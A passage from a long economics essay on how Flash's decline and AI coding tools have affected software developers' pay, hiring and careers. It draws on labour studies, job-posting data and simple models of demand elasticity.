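| Similarity of the jobs applied for to past work | lower | lower still |

The right-hand column is largely an extrapolation. Half the Flash group had spent less than about 13 per cent of their recorded hours on Flash, although the true share was probably higher because some employers didn't label their jobs properly. So the study mostly covers people who used Flash alongside other skills.

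The version published in 2025 keeps the main result. Horton and Tambe found no evidence that pay for Flash work fell on the site. They attribute this to how quickly developers left Flash, particularly younger ones with other skills to sell.

Income can fall even when hourly pay holds steady. A developer who had done only Flash work, at $25 an hour for 100 hours a month, would have earned $2,500 a month. With 20 per cent fewer hours, she would earn $2,000. The estimates of hours are imprecise, but there is no sign that the gap closed within two years. Some people may have made up the difference with work outside the site, but the most specialised developers were also sending more applications, which suggests they wanted more work than they could get.

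*The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020), a research summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, contrasts the muted effect on Flash developers' pay with losses of 15 per cent or more after mass layoffs and plant closures. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the layoff studies measured total earnings, and on that measure the most specialised Flash developers may have lost about as much.

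### Why hourly pay held up

A developer who spends a year on a Flash project earns a wage and also gains skill that lets them charge more the next year. After Jobs's letter, the wage was the same but the extra experience was worth much less. Horton and Tambe argue that this was like a pay cut.

In their model, a career has two periods. The model assumes that beginners work more slowly and earn less than experienced developers, and that experience in one skill doesn't help in the other. Suppose that experienced JavaScript developers earn $40 an hour and beginners $32, and that people value a dollar in the second period at 90 cents. Everyone knows that Flash will be gone by then, so anyone who starts in Flash will have to switch to JavaScript as a beginner.

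| A newcomer's choice | Hourly pay in period 1 | Value of hourly pay in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | $32.00 | 0.9 × $40 = $36.00 | $68.00 |
| Flash, at the same starting pay | $32.00 | 0.9 × $32 = $28.80 | $60.80 |
| Flash, at higher starting pay | $39.20 | 0.9 × $32 = $28.80 | $68.00 |

A newcomer will choose Flash only if it pays 22.5 per cent more than JavaScript. In general:

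Flash pay / JavaScript pay = 1 + *β*(1 − *y*)/*y*

Here *y* is a beginner's output as a share of an experienced developer's (0.8 in the example), and *β* is the value today of a dollar earned later (0.9). The harder a skill is to learn, the lower *y* is, and the more pay a newcomer will want to learn it if it has no future.

An experienced Flash developer in her last period before retirement can earn $32 as a beginner in JavaScript, so she will stay in Flash for anything above that. If there are too many people like her for the remaining work, Flash pay can fall from $40 to $32. If there are too few, employers have to raise pay to attract newcomers.

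The effect on pay therefore depends on how fast demand falls. An 80 per cent drop over five years averages about 28 per cent a year. Freelancers come and go all the time, so the number of Flash developers could shrink that fast if some left and most newcomers chose something else. If all the phone and browser makers had blocked Flash on the same day in 2010, experienced developers would have had no time to leave gradually, and their pay might well have collapsed.

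The rates developers asked for support this explanation. After the letter, younger and middle-aged Flash developers asked for more money for Flash projects than for other work, while older ones asked for about the same for both. Horton and Tambe think the timing and the difference between age groups suggest that developers were considering the skill's future value, though some may have disliked Flash by then.

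Another possible explanation is that Flash developers were just as good at something else and could switch without losing anything. Horton and Tambe tested this by checking how experience affected pay. Flash experience raised what people earned from other work, but by less than experience in that other work did, so people who switched lost some of the value of their experience.

Employers who keep an old technology may not be able to hire for it cheaply. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Tambe said that a risky start-up using technology that nobody else wants has to offer its developers either stability or skills they can sell elsewhere. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) found that skill shortages are greatest when a technology is new and again when it is old. The demand for COBOL programmers in the late 1990s fits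 this pattern.

### Who lost

Outcomes differed greatly by age, which the average does not show. Horton and Tambe did not have developers' ages, so they divided the developers into three groups by the year they finished their education. The oldest group's hourly pay and hours both fell compared with those of similar developers of the same age. The youngest group's hourly pay and hours held steady or rose, but developers in this group had to send more applications.

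Older developers had usually put more into Flash and had fewer working years left to benefit from a new skill. Staying with Flash may therefore have been sensible for some of them, even though it cost them money. Horton and Tambe suggest that employers with old systems might do well to hire older developers, who care less about whether a skill has a future. This could be good for both sides if the employer keeps the system long enough, but someone who takes such a job at 55 and loses it at 58 may find it very hard to get another.

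Results also depended on whether people had a fallback skill, a second skill they could sell when demand for the first one fell. Horton and Tambe compared Flash developers according to the skills listed on their profiles:

| Skills on the developer's profile | After the letter, compared with other Flash developers |
|---|---|
| More than half of them Adobe products | similar hourly pay, fewer hours |
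| HTML5 | more hours |
| C++ or Java, two general programming languages | higher hourly pay |

A developer who knew both Flash and Dreamweaver, Adobe's program for designing web pages, was still at a disadvantage. A second skill was more useful if demand for it didn't depend on the same company. The profiles don't show how good anyone was at each skill, though, and people who knew C++ may have been stronger programmers who would have adapted well anyway. Demand for HTML5 was also growing, so people who knew it might have found more work even if Flash had survived.

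### What former Flash developers said

In the summer of 2017, Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 people who had worked in Flash before the letter. About 90 per cent had cut back on Flash, and about 65 per cent had switched mostly or entirely to other technologies. Several blamed Jobs without being asked about him. The survey covered only people still active on the site, so it left out anyone who had given up freelancing or programming.

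About half said that their Flash hours had fallen significantly, and about 30 per cent said the same of their pay. The pay figure seems to contradict the payment records. However, the question was about the "overall wages" people had earned from Flash, and some may have taken this to mean their total income from it, which would fall with their hours. Alternatively, the people who answered may have done worse than average.

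More than 60 per cent of survey respondents said that learning new skills had been important in adjusting, compared with about 35 per cent for falling back on skills they already had. Those existing skills may have helped partly by making new ones easier to learn. People learned mainly on paid projects and from online forums, and they rated classroom teaching much less important than anything else.

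To get a first project in a new skill, they typically asked for about 40 per cent less than the going rate. A developer who normally charged $30 an hour would have charged $18, losing $1,200 in pay on a 100-hour project. One respondent called it a "pretty good deal to get paid anything at all" while learning. The discount cost less than the year without income that laid-off workers in Silicon Valley could not afford. But this approach depends on employers who will risk a small project on a beginner, which a client hiring through a website can do more easily than a company filling a permanent job.

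### The move to JavaScript

JavaScript was the obvious next step for many Flash developers because it resembles ActionScript. Horton and Tambe end their draft with a farewell in ActionScript:

`var msg:String = "Goodbye World"; trace(msg);`

In JavaScript, this would be:

`var msg = "Goodbye World"; console.log(msg);`

The harder part was learning to lay out pages and make them work in different browsers, which Flash had largely taken care of.

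Remote Synthesis' *What the Web Owes Flash* describes the move away from Flash as seen from inside Adobe. The writer had taken up web development without a computer science degree, learned Flash early and later organised conferences about it. This led to a job as Adobe's community manager for Flash, which he started just after Jobs's letter, but Adobe moved him to web standards less than a year later. From about 2011 he watched large numbers of ActionScript developers take up JavaScript. When he came across an inventive new JavaScript library for games, video or sound, a former Flash developer had very often written it. Many kept quiet about their background because Flash had become so unpopular.

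Keith Peters, a prominent Flash developer, explains why he left Flash in BIT-101's *Flash and Me*. He still thought it was good at what it did, but Adobe had stopped investing in it, and the conferences and forums had gone. He also remembered an MIT graduate who was an expert in one company's system. When the company replaced that system, the programmer found that nobody else used it, and Peters thinks he ended up in data entry. Most of the Flash developers Peters knew had moved to iPhone apps, JavaScript or something else. Some readers replied that they were still happily using Flash, for example in kiosks and museum-style installations.

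People who write about changing careers have usually managed it, so these accounts may be too cheerful. CIO's *5 takeaways from Adobe Flash's death march*, published five years after the letter, describes the harder case of Naomi Spirit, who became a freelance Flash developer just as the letter came out and never got a big Flash project. She was tempted to leave Flash off her CV because it made her look out of date. When she took a course in JavaScript and HTML5, she found that everyone else on it also had a Flash background, so she would be competing with them for beginners' work.

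There was enough of that work because the web development market was growing and far larger than the Flash market. AI may not leave developers a similar skill to move to, which is the main reason for caution in applying the Flash case to it. The results might also have been worse for employees, who can't change skills one small project at a time. Horton and Tambe followed people for well under a decade, which is too short to rule out a slow loss like that of the French engineers who joined the 1990s technology boom.

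### Skills that keep changing

A developer who moved from Flash to JavaScript would probably have to learn something else a few years later. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared the skills requested in American online job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as obsolete if it was common in 2007 but had disappeared or become at least five times rarer by 2019. Flash and ActionScript both met this definition. About 16 per cent of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs in 2007 asked for a skill that later became obsolete, and 47 per cent of those in 2019 asked for at least one new skill.

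In computing and engineering, employers asked for a new skill in about 41 per cent of advertisements, both for beginners' jobs and for jobs requiring at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, employers asked experienced people for new skills less often than they asked beginners.

Deming and Noray argue that this constant change is why technical degrees pay best early in a career. Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering earn about 45 per cent more than most other graduates in their mid-twenties, but only 33 per cent more by the age of 50. In Deming and Noray's model, pay *n* years after graduation is:

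pay = *w*(*H* + *na*)(1 − *Δ*)*ⁿ*

*H* is the skill a graduate starts with, *a* is the skill gained each year, *Δ* is the share of the job's tasks that change each year, and *w* is what the career pays for each unit of skill. Suppose two graduates each start with 100 units of skill and gain 10 a year. One starts on $60,000 in a career where 6 per cent of tasks change each year, and the other starts on $50,000 in a career where 2 per cent do. After five years, the first earns about $66,100 and the second about $67,800, because more of the first graduate's skill has become obsolete.

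Unlike the graduate in this example, real technical graduates are still ahead at 50. Their pay rises with age, but more slowly than other people's. Deming and Noray mostly compared people of different ages in the same years, so some of the gap may reflect differences between generations, although they found a similar pattern in surveys that go back further. Stronger evidence for their explanation is that the pay advantage shrinks for people in technical jobs, whatever they studied, but grows for computer science and engineering graduates who work in other fields.

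Many people with technical degrees eventually leave technical work. Among working computer science and engineering graduates, 59 per cent are in computing or engineering jobs at age 26, but only 41 per cent are at 50. Almost all of the drop comes from moves into management outside those fields. Some of these people would have become managers even if their skills had gone out of date slowly, so the drop probably overstates how many left because they were tired of starting again.

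## Developers' jobs since AI coding tools arrived

In the early 2020s developers had to adapt to AI systems that wrote code, and a downturn arrived at almost the same time. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came out in 2021, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Money became tighter between the two releases. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, the pandemic boom in online services was ending, and a change in American tax law made developers more expensive to employ.

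### Coding jobs before and after ChatGPT

Crane and Soto designed their method of separating occupation shocks from industry shocks for this situation. They apply it to "coders", people in about ten occupations where programming is an important skill. These include software developers, computer programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. Coders held about 5.7 million American jobs in November 2022, or 3.7 per cent of the total.

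A score based on the government's list of software developers' tasks would have excluded them, because the list hardly mentions coding. Crane and Soto overrode the score after reading responses to a census survey in which many developers say that they write code.

The number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 per cent a year since. The table separates the part of the slowdown that coders shared with the rest of their industries from the part specific to coders.

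| Industries | Growth a year before ChatGPT | Growth a year since | Slowdown (points) | Particular to coders | Due to the industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Those with at least 10% coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The last column is the whole slowdown minus the part specific to coders, and small differences are due to rounding. The bottom row, which includes banks, is the most informative. These industries did slightly better after 2022 than before, yet growth in their coding jobs halved, which a slump in the technology sector can't easily explain.

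AI's effect is less clear in the industries with the most coders. By the same measure, coders there were already falling behind their colleagues by about 2.4 per cent a year before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap.

The timing is also uncertain. In Crane and Soto's chart, the gap between the actual number of coding jobs and the number predicted from industry growth widens noticeably only in mid-2024, which would fit with employers waiting to see how good the tools became. But a statistical test for sudden changes in the trend dates the change to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto think the test is detecting the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI, but acknowledge that their samples are too noisy to settle the matter.

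The result holds when the pandemic, the years 2022 and 2023, or software developers are excluded. Most versions of the test show no similar slowdown in the occupations least exposed to AI. The result is less robust to changes in which occupations count as coding. When that group is about a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates still have the same sign, but about half are no longer statistically significant.

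### Testing the method on older occupations

Crane and Soto also tried the method on ten occupations whose history since 1980 economists know fairly well.

| What the method found | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Demand for the occupation fell | bank tellers, bookkeepers, telephone operators, data entry keyers |
| The occupation mostly followed its industries | sewing machine operators, petroleum and mining engineers, pharmacists, security guards |
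| Demand for the occupation rose | paralegals, programmers of machine tools |

Bank tellers are a good test of the method because their numbers hardly changed after cash machines spread. The method shows that the number of tellers would have grown rapidly if tellers had kept their share of bank staff, so it correctly detects that machines had taken over some of their work. It can't detect that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which helped banks open more branches and employ more tellers.

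None of the ten occupations is in software, and Crane and Soto did not test the method on the dot-com bust. That test would be valuable because the bust came before any AI tool existed and hit the industries where many developers worked. If the method attributed much of the fall in programmers' jobs between 2000 and 2003 to an occupation shock, that would suggest a shortage of money can produce the same pattern as a new tool, and some of the 3.2 points would be in doubt.

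### Record employment with slower growth

People who think AI has done developers little harm often point out that there are more developers than ever. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, notes that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay rose slightly, to about $148,000. The household survey also found more developers in 2025 than in 2024.

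An occupation sets a new record every year that it grows at all, however slowly. Starting from Crane and Soto's count of 5.735 million coding jobs in November 2022, three years of growth at different rates would give:

| Growth a year | Jobs after three years | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9%, the old rate | 6.62 million | 885,000 |
| 2.45%, half the old rate | 6.17 million | 432,000 |
| 1.0%, roughly the actual rate | 5.91 million | 174,000 |

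All three rows are record highs. "Half the former growth" describes coders outside the coder-heavy industries, while growth for coders as a whole has dropped to about a fifth of its former rate. The bottom row has 711,000 fewer additional jobs than the top one, a difference that someone who already has a job may hardly notice but that would matter a great deal to a graduate looking for a first job.

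Crane and Soto attribute about 500,000 missing jobs to the shock particular to coders. Most of the people who would have held those jobs probably found other work, some of it in occupations that now involve more coding, so Crane and Soto do not claim that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy.

The shortfall also doesn't prove that the tools already do those people's work. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and dismissing people costs money, so an employer who expects to need fewer developers in two years may stop hiring now. In that case, employers would have to start hiring again if the tools did less than expected.

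### The 19 per cent gap for young workers

Slower growth has affected the youngest workers most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI can do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

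Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were then about 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

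The 19 per cent figure is often quoted in discussions of software, but it covers all the most exposed occupations, which include customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists as well as developers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls only from 19.3 to 19.0 points.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a notable decline in the number of the youngest software developers, while the number of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew. The chart showing this pattern separates developers by age but doesn't give exact figures.

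Employers have produced the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employers. Reduced hiring alone can have this effect. A hypothetical firm hires 25 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, it will have 80 in that age group after four years, although nobody has lost a job. During those four years, 25 people a year still turn 26, so the older group looks unaffected.

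The effect should reach older age groups later, as the smaller intakes get older. It may already be showing among workers aged 26 to 30, whose employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in the least exposed by 5 to 7 points, depending on the sample, though the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

Base pay has changed much less than employment, as with Flash freelancers. The reason may be different this time, because many of the young people missing from today's payrolls never had these jobs and so could not have left them. For a time, young developers' pay grew faster than older developers', perhaps because employers had cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits.

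Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to learn, check or improve their own work. The researchers based this distinction on how people had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A general slump would not obviously produce this difference, so the finding is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

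### Education, earlier trends and the sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused, partly because education may explain some of the difference between occupations. In their preferred sample for testing other explanations, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen 18 points behind that in the least exposed. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to 9 points and is only marginally significant.

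The right figure depends on why education matters. If the pandemic disrupted students' learning and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the 9-point figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the 18-point figure is closer.

The two sets of occupations were also moving apart before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and mid-2020. They have since lost about 30, which reversed that gain and left them about 17 points below their relative position before the pandemic.

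ADP's clients are also not typical American employers. The sample has too many large firms and manufacturers and very few firms with fewer than ten staff, so it would miss young developers who had gone to small start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance.

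The payroll records and the survey disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, so the disagreement matters less for developers. Many developers work in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll records and 21.3 in the survey. But the survey's margin of error is wide, and its result for professional services is compatible with a gap of anywhere from 7 to 35 points.

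### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Rising interest rates are a plausible cause because many software firms raise money on the promise of profits years away. An investor who can earn 1 per cent elsewhere will pay about $905,000 today for $1 million in ten years. At 5 per cent, the investor will pay only about $614,000. When rates rose in 2022, start-ups could therefore raise less money to pay developers.

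Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to this argument in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August version of the payroll study, allowing for this sensitivity changes the estimated gap by only a tenth of a point.

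That is good evidence about exposed occupations in general but weaker evidence about developers. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on how employment responded to them before 2020, and it mostly reflects industries that make or build things. It may underestimate the effect of higher rates on software firms that had grown used to a decade of low ones.

In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that when they allow for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline among exposed young workers becomes clear only in 2024. They accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses, and they say the "precipitous decline" in young developers' employment has various causes.

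In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) added in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these firm-level estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method. The 2024 date is therefore less certain than it seemed in February, although Crane and Soto's gap also widened that year.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is the most convincing explanation for the first part of the slump. Employment at software publishers grew by nearly 9 per cent a year before the pandemic and by more than 10 per cent a year between early 2020 and late 2022, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto compared the coder-heavy industries with others and found that total employment in the coder-heavy ones is now about where their pre-pandemic growth would predict. They consider this consistent with a return to normal after a hiring spree.

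The pandemic hiring spree at software firms doesn't explain why coders have fared worse than their own colleagues, including in industries outside technology. If it were the whole explanation, the losses should also have stopped once employers had shed their surplus staff. Among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, the losses continued for more than three years after the pandemic gains had gone, by which time interest rates had begun to fall.

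Before the tax change took effect in 2022, companies could deduct the whole cost of research and development, which usually includes developers' salaries, from their taxable income in the year they paid it. They then had to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that had sales of $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries would have no taxable profit under the old rule. If it could deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it would have a taxable profit of $800,000 and, at a rate of 21 per cent, owe $168,000 that it didn't have. It could deduct the rest later, but meanwhile it might well hire fewer developers.

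Few studies have examined how companies responded to the tax change. Crane and Soto cite one that found a fall in research spending and another, covering more firms and years, that found no fall in firms' own research. The slowdown among coders also appears in industries that employ relatively few of them, where the tax change should have mattered less, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they leave out technology firms. The tax change may have led some developers to lose their jobs, especially at start-ups, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern well.

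Remote work is harder to rule out. SIEPR notes that young staff may learn less when they work apart from experienced colleagues, which would give employers who allow remote work less reason to hire beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found the link. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

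SIEPR concludes in its brief that causes other than AI plausibly explain the declines around 2022, and that AI became a more plausible cause by 2024, when the tools were much better and more firms used them. That seems right for developers too. SIEPR is sceptical of companies that blame layoffs on AI, because some want to free up cash for AI investment or to cut staff they hired during the pandemic. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were visible less in layoffs than in merged roles and in hiring that never happened.

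Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR cites a British study that found a similar decline in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI. It also cites a large Danish study that found AI had changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

### Openings and hires in 2026

Growth in advertised jobs for engineers has slowed. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), published in November, uses a database of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies around the world. Openings for engineers, who are mostly software developers at such companies, grew by 29 per cent in 2024, 15 per cent in 2025 and only 2.5 per cent over the past year. There were fewer of these openings in November than in March.

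Hiring looks weaker than job openings. The number of software engineers hired by American companies has fallen every year since its peak, from 239,000 in 2022 to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026. Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44 per cent while hires have fallen by 17 per cent. If both figures covered the same employers, companies would now be making about 42 per cent fewer hires per opening.

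Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. That may be true of people with rare skills, but the data cover openings worldwide and only American hires, so some of the hiring may have happened elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention research in which AI led employers to post more jobs, with less intention of filling them. The number of hires is probably a better guide for developers than the number of advertisements.

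SIEPR reports more hopeful data from the job site Indeed, where advertisements for software developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations. Indeed carries advertisements from every kind of employer, so demand may be growing outside the technology companies in Rachitsky's database. But the growth started from a low base. Crane and Soto report that developer openings on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and then stayed mostly flat.

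Payroll records are a better guide to seniority than job advertisements, because an employer can call a job "junior" and still hire someone with five years' experience. In the ADP data, a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022 between young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI, but there was no comparable gap in employment for experienced workers. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane University, says companies now ask for graduates who can skip the junior job and go straight into something like middle management. Tracy Camp, head of the Computing Research Association, has urged employers to keep hiring beginners, because otherwise they will run short of mid-career staff within a few years.

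### Where new graduates find work

Mattei and Camp spoke to Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) for the Associated Press report *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*. The agency calculated that about 7.1 per cent of recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering were unemployed. Graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have jobs. SIEPR puts unemployment among all recent graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up from 4 per cent three years earlier.

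Part of the problem is that the number of recent computing graduates roughly tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. They enrolled when coding jobs were growing by nearly 5 per cent a year, but many entered the job market after growth fell to 1 per cent. Even without AI, that slowdown would have left many of them competing for too few entry-level jobs.

Universities say that most graduates eventually find work, but increasingly at smaller companies that want help with AI, rather than at the technology giants. Jack Zemke sent out hundreds of applications before he graduated from Tulane. Then an employee of a civil engineering firm heard him describe a group project, an AI search tool, at a conference. The firm wanted someone to promote the use of AI, and Zemke worked there for a year before an AI start-up hired him. A forestry company has also called Georgia Tech's recruiters.

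Small firms outside technology also gained staff after the dot-com bust, so these graduates may be following an earlier pattern. Zemke found his opening through a casual contact in an industry that was still hiring. But the examples come from universities, which have good reason to publicize their successes, and they don't show what such jobs pay or how long they last. Demand may also be limited, since a forestry company may need only one person to set up its AI systems.

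The route is also closed to many foreign graduates. They usually need an employer to sponsor a work visa, and small firms often have nobody who knows how to do it. Collins Kibet, a Kenyan who graduated from Southern New Hampshire University, says interviewers fall silent when they learn that he needs sponsorship. He started his own software company because nobody would hire him.

Some universities have changed how they prepare students. Before a group of Georgia Tech students began internships at AT&T, their professors found out what the company wanted and trained the students for a month. Flash developers similarly learned new skills on real projects for paying clients, but here the university bears part of the cost.

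By spring 2026, enrolment in computing at four-year institutions had fallen by 8.4 per cent. Students starting a degree now can therefore expect somewhat less competition for jobs in 2030. They cannot count on a recovery like the one after the dot-com bust, because employers may not need as many beginners even when they have money to hire.

### Experienced developers and moves to other fields

Experienced developers have mostly kept their jobs, but some find the work more stressful. For *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked software professionals how AI had made their work harder and whether it worried them about their future careers. They analysed answers from 121 people in 26 countries, collected up to the beginning of August. Technostress is the strain of using and adapting to technology, including the fear of losing one's job and the burden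 of constant updates.

Developers felt the strain of learning new tools, managing the extra work that came with AI, taking responsibility for technical work done with its help, and preparing for careers they could no longer predict. Flash developers could see which skill to learn next, but a developer who learns to supervise an AI system this year may find that next year's system needs a different kind of supervision, or less of it.

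The survey can't show how common these worries are. De Souza Santos and colleagues recruited 102 of the 121 respondents through a website that pays people to take part in research, and 16 from a single South American company. They asked mainly about difficulties, and because they chose people who used AI at work, the survey leaves out developers who refused to use it or had left the profession. They treat the results as preliminary and are collecting more responses.

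Evidence that developers are leaving for other fields is thin. In the ADP records, the rate at which people switch between occupations more and less exposed to AI has not changed much since 2021, so there is no sign of a rush into jobs that AI can't do. This is a rough test, because a developer who became an accountant would have changed careers but would still be in the most exposed group.

Product management, the job of deciding what software should do and for whom, is an adjacent field where demand has held up better. Openings for product managers have grown by 56 per cent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 per cent for engineers. Among the five main roles in Rachitsky's hiring data, product managers' share of hires rose from 16 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent. However, hiring has been flat or falling in all five roles, so their share rose mainly because their hiring fell less than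 that of the others. The work is close to what already distinguished developers from programmers, so an experienced developer should be a reasonable candidate.

Nobody has yet tracked developers who have left the profession since 2022, the way the Sphere Institute tracked California's technology workers after 2000. Doing this with ADP's main sample would be difficult, because its records stop covering anyone who moves to a firm outside the sample.

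## Would cheaper programming by AI again mean more developers?

Most optimistic forecasts for developers are based on the idea that AI will make software so much cheaper that people will buy far more of it, and employers will need more developers to produce it. Bessen, who works on technology policy at Boston University's law school, put figures to this argument in March 2026. American software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3 per cent a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year between 2003 and 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. Because output has grown faster than output per developer, employers have needed more developers. Their number reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out.

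The record 2.5 million is a single month's figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' average for 2025 was 2,254,000, so chance variation or a broader definition probably explains part of the record. Bessen calls the productivity figures since 2022 only suggestive, because they cover three years. He also cites case studies in which AI raised software output per developer by 30 per cent, 50 per cent or more. Productivity had already more than doubled since 2003 while jobs grew, and he finds it hard to see why another 50 per cent would reduce them.

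On Bessen's figures, if output grows by 9.3 per cent a year and output per developer by 3.9 per cent, the number of developers grows by 5.2 per cent. If output per developer grows by 6.0 per cent instead, with the same growth in output, the number of developers grows by only 3.1 per cent. Faster productivity growth therefore raises job growth only if it speeds up output growth by even more. Bessen gives a single growth rate for output, so his report doesn't show whether that has happened.

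### How productivity affects the number of jobs

Whether output speeds up enough depends on the elasticity of demand. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model of one industry to work out how this elasticity affects employment. The industry's output, *q*, is its labour, *L*, multiplied by its productivity, *A*. Competition keeps the price, *p*, equal to the labour cost per unit, which is the wage, *w*, divided by *A*, so the price halves when productivity doubles.

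The calculation is easiest if the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price. Buyers then want *q* = *kp*⁻ᵉ, where *k* stands for everything else that affects demand. Replacing *p* with *w*/*A* gives the labour the industry needs:

*L* = *q*/*A* = *kw*⁻ᵉ*A*ᵉ⁻¹

If *w* and *k* stay the same, labour changes in proportion to productivity, *A*, raised to the power *e* − 1, so higher productivity creates jobs if the elasticity, *e*, is above 1 and destroys them if it is below 1.

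Suppose again that employers commission 100 programs a year at 1,000 hours each, and that a tool halves both the hours and the price.

| Elasticity | Programs commissioned | Hours of labour | Change in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50,000 | −50% |
| 0.7 | 162 | 81,000 | −19% |
| 1 | 200 | 100,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141,000 | +41% |

Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do could still disagree about whether developers will gain or lose jobs, because one assumes a demand elasticity of 1.5 and the other 0.7. O'Reilly imagines AI making programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for useful programming grow twentyfold, so that employers need twice as many programmers. If lower prices created all those opportunities, the elasticity would be about 1.3. But O'Reilly assumes the twentyfold increase only for the sake of argument.

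The effect on developers' work also depends on how far prices fall as productivity rises. Software companies pay for salespeople, support staff and computers as well as developers, and a company with few competitors can keep its savings as profit. If developers' labour accounts for half of a program's $100,000 price and a tool halves the labour needed, the price falls only to $75,000, even when the company passes on the whole saving. At an elasticity of 1.5, buyers commission 54 per cent more programs, but each takes half as much labour, so developers' hours fall by 23 per cent. Their hours would rise only if the elasticity were above about 2.4.

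AI tools also cost money. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves.

The model also assumes that every program needs some human labour and that developers supply it. If AI produced software with no human help, demand could grow a hundredfold without creating any jobs for developers. If nurses and accountants made their own programs, they would do the extra work instead of developers. The formula also describes employment only after buyers have found new uses for cheap software, which can take years, while an employer can stop hiring in a week.

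### Why past growth doesn't reveal the elasticity

The elasticity of demand for software is hard to estimate from past growth. People bought much more software as programming became cheaper, but phones, the web and cloud computing raised demand in the same years. A shop that started selling online in 1999 needed software because its customers had gone online, and might have paid for it even if programming had become no cheaper.

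In the formula, such changes raise *k*. Two invented explanations can therefore fit the same history, in which output grows by 9.3 per cent a year and productivity by 4 per cent. In the first, buyers respond strongly to lower prices and other causes add little to output. In the second, buyers respond weakly and most of the growth in output comes from the web and phones.

| | Elasticity of 1.5 | Elasticity of 0.7 |
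|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in demand from other causes | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Growth in jobs if productivity grows by 4% a year | +5.1% | +5.1% |
| Growth in jobs if productivity grows by 6% a year | +6.1% | +4.5% |
| Growth in jobs if productivity grows by 30% a year | +17.5% | −1.7% |

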